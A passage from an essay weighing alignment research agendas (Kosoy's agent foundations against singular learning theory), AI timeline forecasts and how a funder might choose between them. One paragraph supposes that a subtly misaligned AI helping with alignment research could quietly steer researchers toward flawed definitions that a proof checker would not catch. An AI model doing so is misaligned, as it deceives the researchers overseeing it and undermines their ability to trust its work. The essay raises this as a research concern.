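Kosoy's order of problems also reflects her doubt that improving today's kind of AI can make it safe. She explained this in a 2025 online discussion of a list of AI safety priorities that Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, had posted. Demski wanted researchers to develop safer technology that AI companies could switch to. The options ranged from small changes to existing systems, through a large-scale version of infra-Bayesianism, to an entirely new theory. Demski said the right choice depended partly on how much time was left.

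A commenter suggested that an infra-Bayesian system able to compete with large language models would probably be an ordinary language model with a change to the later stage of training, the stage that makes it an agent. The change would encourage the model to behave cautiously in unfamiliar situations. The commenter thought few of the theorems would carry over, and was especially doubtful about those that assume a world without traps.

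Kosoy replied that she did not usually regard "building a safer LLM agent" as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess at such a route was Physicalist Superimitation. More importantly, she thought researchers had to complete the theory of agents before they could be confident about which approaches were promising. She declined to speculate in public about practical versions of infra-Bayesianism because she thought spreading the information might be dangerous.

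The commenter doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents, at least soon. Kosoy explained that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, so that engineers can use it to build communication systems. She also gave the example of computational complexity theory, where many central conjectures remain unproved but researchers can say precisely what complexity is and work it out for many problems. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word than "complete". Her condition is therefore less demanding than it sounded, but it still leaves open how good the theory must be before anyone can choose a design.

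Kosoy and the commenter agreed on more than their exchange first suggests. Both thought that safer language-model agents would probably fail and that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency. The commenter had discussed such agents only because Demski's post seemed to assume very short timelines, and agreed with Kosoy once she had explained what she meant by completing the theory and how much time she thought remained.

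### Fifteen years or one

In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy expected AI to take "multiple decades" to pose an existential risk, and called forecasts of ten years or less a little extreme. In the 2025 discussion she was more cautious but still thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect far less time in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. They all now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, an AI company with such researchers would rather keep them and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

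Their largest single source was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI itself. They then tried several ways of projecting progress forward:

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
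|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match the estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, because several rely on recent data from one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. A model that was so wrong could be wrong again in either direction. But the error would have to be very large for Kosoy's estimate to be right. Even if a superhuman AI researcher took five times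 as long to arrive as the straight-line method predicts, it would arrive in about 2031, whereas 15 years from 2025 is 2040.

Kosoy made her estimate before any of this evidence existed. Her work since then is still foundational. For example, the *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory includes her talk on ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may offer several predictions at once. This is weak evidence of her current view of timelines, because the argument for theory she gave Petillo does not depend on a particular date. She said that if governments manage to delay dangerous AI, they will only gain time, which people will need to use to develop foundations.

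What short timelines imply therefore depends on whether there is a pause. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, ideally followed by an international agreement. If that happened and lasted ten years, there would again be enough time to follow Kosoy's order. Without a pause, she thinks nobody is likely to make a noticeable difference to the risk within two years "with any method". On that view, very short timelines are no reason to switch to networks, because work on networks would also come too late.

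The second half of this argument is more doubtful. Wang and Murfet went from proposing patterning to working experiments in less than a year, though only on small models and simple tasks. This shows that researchers who study networks can get usable results within the period that worries Lifland and colleagues, though not that they could make a frontier system safe in two years. Kosoy's list, by contrast, puts an aligned design at the end.

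### Handing unfinished theory to AI

AI that speeds up research could shorten both lists. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes this case for agent foundations. If AI systems do much of the alignment research just before they become dangerous, human researchers will have to tell them what to work on. A half-finished theory could guide those instructions, even if people alone would have needed decades to make it practical. The AI would then develop ideas that humans had already judged promising and rely less on its own judgement of what to pursue.

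Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, gives a reason to expect AI's help to be uneven. Designing and running experiments is the most obvious fit for current AI. Cotton-Barratt treats this separately from conceptual research, which relies on theory or judgement to clarify what alignment researchers are aiming for and how they could measure it. Singular learning theory has many experiments that AI could run, such as estimating λ at thousands of checkpoints, but deciding which measurements are relevant to safety is conceptual work.

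The work on Kosoy's list also varies in how easily it can be checked. Experts can check a proof once the conjecture is stated precisely, but the choice of what to prove is harder to check. In the password game, for example, Kosoy concluded that the usual guarantee was badly chosen. An AI asked only to prove theorems could produce hundreds of correct results about the wrong guarantee. If it were subtly misaligned, it might also steer researchers towards definitions that leave out something people care about, and a proof checker would not detect the omission.

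AI assistance gives people a reason to work on the problems on each list that need the most judgement. For Kosoy's programme, these are largely the definitions, which she already puts first. For singular learning theory, they concern how structure relates to safe behaviour, and researchers could leave more of the routine measurement to AI.

### One post to fill

A funder who can pay for only one researcher would find it hard to choose by following either programme's order of problems. UK AISI's call for research illustrates the difficulty, because it follows neither order. UK AISI instead organises learning theory by what can make learning fail, such as a change in the data, a misleading reward or an attack, and asks for work from both programmes.

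One of its questions is whether susceptibilities can show what change in the training data would produce a desired change in behaviour. Another concerns a "data distribution compiler" that would work out the data from a specification of the model's properties. UK AISI wants Kosoy's programme to produce a regret bound that holds when the world contains traps and may lie outside the agent's hypotheses, with password games as the main test. It also asks whether infra-Bayesian learners will settle into stable behaviour when they face different opponents in every round.

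A few questions combine the approaches. UK AISI asks whether researchers could extend Kosoy's ambiguous online learning to deep networks. If they could, a measure of difficulty from that theory might predict how well a network resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety training. A researcher could work on this without deciding whether to study agents or networks first.

For the other questions, the funder has to compare results that would arrive at different times. Suppose that a project on susceptibilities would take two years to become useful and a project on traps would take ten. The chances below are invented, but they show how beliefs about the future affect the decision:

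| View of the future | Susceptibilities ready in time | Traps ready in time | How many times more useful the work on traps would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines, or a long pause | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Short timelines, no pause | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Short timelines, no pause, AI speeds up both projects | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

This leaves out the chance that dangerous AI will not use deep learning. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody knows whether today's algorithms will lead to human-level AI. If there is a 50% chance that they won't, and if the work on susceptibilities would then be useless, its 95% falls to 47.5%. With long timelines, the work on traps would then be the better choice even if it were no more useful than the work on susceptibilities. With short timelines, there is less time for a different kind of AI to replace deep learning, so the funder should make a smaller correction.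 However, an AI that is superhuman at AI research might quickly invent the replacement.

The funder also has to find somebody to do the work. In her appeal, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary, overheads and conference travel. The page shows that the project raised nothing. That is weak evidence about how funders rate the programme, because CORAL and Kosoy had received money that year from several other sources, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

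The appeal is more informative about the risks. Kosoy lists three likely causes of failure, including that CORAL might not find a suitable recruit and that the person it hired might not be skilled enough. Training would also take up part of the year. Nate Soares has argued that adding people to an alignment programme usually does little to speed it up. Kosoy answers that her agenda has many problems ready for new researchers to work on in parallel. This helps only if the researchers can solve them, so a funder who already knows an excellent theorist or experimenter may have a better basis for a decision than either list provides.

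If the candidates are equally good, a funder who accepts the forecasts of November 2026 and expects no pause should probably choose the work on susceptibilities. The theorist becomes the better choice if the funder expects a long pause or gives much more weight to Kosoy's timelines. In that case team size matters too, because one more researcher would increase CORAL's staff by half but a group of 40 by only 2.5%.
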